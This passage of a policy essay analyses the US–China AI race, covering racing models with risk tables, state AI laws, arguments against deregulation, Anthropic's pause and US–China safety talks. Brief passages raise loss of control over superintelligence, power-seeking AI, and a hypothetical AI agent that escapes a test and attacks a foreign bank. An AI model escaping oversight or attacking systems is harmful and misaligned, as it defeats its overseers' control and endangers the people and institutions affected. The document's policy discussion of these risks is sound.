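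If every team instead knows every other team's ability, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its safety just enough to discourage the runner-up from competing. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to overtake, which would give it less than a 30% chance of a success worth 1. Not competing gives it a 60% chance of a result worth 0.5, or 0.3 on average, so it stays behind. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

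Armstrong and colleagues also examined teams that know only their own ability. The strongest team still wins, and weaker teams take more risk. Their formulas give these risks of disaster. Each later row changes one number from the first.

| Situation | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
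| Less hostility, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Ability counts for more, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, and so does giving ability more weight. More teams usually raise the risk, except when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. With hostility e = 0.5 and ability weight µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

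Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. American and Chinese developers know a good deal about each other, since they publish test results and CAISI examines Chinese models, so the last column fits them best. In that column, a leader with a small lead over a hated rival takes almost no precautions.

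### Adding time and safety research

The model leaves out much of what governments argue about. Teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. There are no agreements between teams, no regulators and no learning from safety research. The model also treats complete precautions as removing all danger, and every team as equally hostile to every other, although an American developer may mind losing to an American competitor less than losing to a Chinese one. Because the model has a single prize, it fits a race to superintelligence much better than a contest for market share.

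Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time, computing power and safety knowledge that builds up. In its scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate the programming side of AI research and try to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. They get there in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe if they race, and in 69 months with a risk of about 6% if a common rule limits how much computing power each may use for research.

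The 75% is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk of racing is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers, but even the direction depends on safety research making each month of delay useful.

Gan also finds that companies partly cancel out safety measures by speeding up. If each company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk drops from 75% to 54%. The risk would drop further if the companies didn't respond to safer development by raising their spending on research from 50% to 75%.

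### The race as an argument against state laws

The race framing has most directly affected American policy in the fight over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on these laws as part of a budget bill. Arbel and Tokson collected the arguments for it. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium important in the race against China, a lobbyist said separate state rules would slow the country down, and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, three weeks before the White House released the Plan.

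In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which he justified by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. He created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order depends on judges and Congress.

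States continued to pass AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which will begin in 2028.

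The year since SB 53 took effect tests the claim that state rules would make America lose the race, and American progress sped up during that time. Paperwork requirements like SB 53's evidently don't stop developers who earn billions. But SB 53 is a light law, so its record is little evidence of what would happen under a rule that made developers wait for approval. Supporters of a single federal law also reasonably point out that smaller companies can't easily follow different rules in fifty states.

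### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He asks whether deregulation would bring the security its supporters promise, leaving aside whether the race metaphor is accurate. He finds that it would do so only if three things were true.

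To be justified, deregulation would have to produce a lasting lead. Abiri counters that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on standard tests shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That measurement ended around the release of DeepSeek R1, when the gap was unusually small, but the American lead of four to nine months since then still supports his point. A lead of a few months doesn't justify permanently repealing a safety law.

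The racing argument against regulation also assumes that regulation would slow innovation substantially. Abiri cites companies that found clear rules helpful because uncertainty about liability had held them back. Abiri also cites research that found environmental rules had only small effects on competitiveness, though the comparison is imperfect because a carmaker has years to adapt to a new emissions standard. If the American lead is six months, a six-month review before each release could erase it, while a duty to report incidents would cause almost no delay.

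China's rules are better evidence for Abiri's argument. Since 2023, China has required many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before launch. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, with far less computing power.

The remaining assumption is that developing AI faster makes a country safer. Abiri argues that deregulation would make propaganda and cyberattacks easier in the near term, then make it easier for small groups to get help with biological weapons, and eventually encourage companies to release AGI they can't control. Each country's deregulation would also expose other countries to these dangers. The argument is strong for biological weapons, because pathogens spread across borders, but weaker for domestic rules on matters such as hiring, which have little to do with national security.

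Arbel and Tokson reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. They think an American lead in AI is worth having, but no more so than a lead in medicines or cars, which governments regulate after comparing costs with benefits. They also warn that in a race, commanders will hand more decisions to machines because people are slower.

### Three dangers of racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues warn that a country racing to superintelligence could lose, could start a war, or could build something that nobody can control.

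The chance of losing is a weak argument against racing by itself, because a country that doesn't race can lose too. It becomes a good argument if racing provokes an opponent who would otherwise have stayed out, because the United States could then lose to a competitor it created.

War could start in several ways. AI may leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Governments can't count AI capability the way they counted missiles and planes during the Cold War, so two rivals might both expect to win the same war. A government might also attack first if it believed that a rival was about to become unbeatable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would risk nuclear war over a technology that many still regard as science fiction, but they think the danger would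 grow if an opponent's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because the United States and China both care who controls its chip factories.

Rendall and colleagues worry most about losing control of AI. A race leaves less time for safety research, draws money away from it and encourages secrecy, and the least cautious developer may decide what happens to everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

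These dangers concern superintelligence, and most of them apply much less to the contest for customers that Sacks and Krishnan described. For example, a company can sell Kenya an American data center without skipping a safety test. But the companies competing for customers are also the ones racing to build superintelligence, and they use the revenue from customers to fund more powerful models.

### The case for staying ahead

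The best-known reply is that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will take the lead. Vance made this argument when he warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

A numerical example shows when the reply is right. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% risk of causing a disaster if it wins, a careless rival has a 30% risk, and the careful developer has an 80% chance of winning. The total risk is 14%. Now suppose slowing down would cut the careful developer's risk to 5%. If it also cut the developer's chance of winning to 40%, the total risk would rise to 20%. If it cut that chance only to 70%, the total would fall to 12.5%, and slowing down would be worthwhile.

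The answer therefore depends on how close the rival is and how much less careful it is. Chinese developers are close, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke dispute that China is careless. They say American policymakers too often hear that it has little intention of regulating AI, and they point to a Chinese counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, and to China's global governance plan. However, much of China's regulation concerns political content, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones. The evidence doesn't settle which country's developers would be more careful with superintelligence.

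Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would give America time to work on safety. A developer nine months ahead can stop for three months to study a worrying result and still be first. The Armstrong model supports this, because in it a leader's safety rises with the size of its lead. In Aschenbrenner's account, America would then offer China a deal from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan assumes too much. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without attacking, and then accept America's terms. The American government would have to care enough about safety to use its lead to work on it, and the lead would have to be large enough to allow that. The plan also requires that no one inside the country be able to seize the power that superintelligence would bring. If a race makes both countries hurry, it may leave them without the extra time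 for safety that it was supposed to provide.

Defenders of the Plan can also point to its safety program. One chapter recommends that DARPA, the military research agency, lead research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and on keeping AI systems under control. Other chapters call for better ways to test AI and for the security tests that CAISI has since begun. The Plan therefore does not pursue speed alone, but it provides no money for the research and no power to stop a release if a test goes badly.

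### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic tried slowing down alone at the end of November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller research projects continued.

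Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The figure comes from a model, but a small effect makes sense because competitors keep working and Anthropic's researchers can use the time for other experiments.

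The estimate supports the claim that one company can't slow AI down much. But it undermines the claim that one company's pause would help China, because OpenAI and Google would keep developing their models and the American lead would hardly change. The lead would shrink far more if every American developer stopped for six weeks. At the recent pace, they would lose between a sixth and a third of their four-to-nine-month lead.

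In Gan's model, restraint by one company has a larger effect because the model assumes a much longer and deeper slowdown. If one of three companies nearly stops its capability research, the other two also slow down somewhat, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Both estimates suggest that a pause works much better when everyone has to join it.

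### Trump's changing statements

Trump's statements have moved between racing and caution. The Associated Press reported that in mid-September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and Rendall and colleagues quote him from the same period as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

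In early November, Trump told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

These positions are more compatible than they first appear. Trump accepts safety measures that companies adopt voluntarily but opposes binding ones. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it could reduce the danger somewhat but would not slow the race.

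### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments began discussing AI risks in earnest in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, officials spoke of "standard guardrails" for AI, but The Next Web found no schedule, working group or signed text. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). A separate dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*).

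The incident channel could reduce the risk of accidental war. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick warning could persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to send such warnings promptly. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

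Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The new promise covers far more, but it is harder to check. An inspector can't tell from a drone's hardware whether a person approved its last strike, and a person who approves every AI suggestion within a second is involved only in name.

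The talks count against Arbel and Tokson's claim that cooperation on safety is inconceivable while leaders think in terms of a race, because Trump reached these agreements while still talking about winning. But none of the agreements requires a developer in either country to do anything differently. In November, Abiri proposed in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

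Such a joint rule would need a way to detect cheating, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would accept enough inspection. They think shared safety research has a better chance, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An American developer that found a reliable way to control superintelligence would have the same reason to tell its Chinese competitors, provided the method didn't also make their models more capable.
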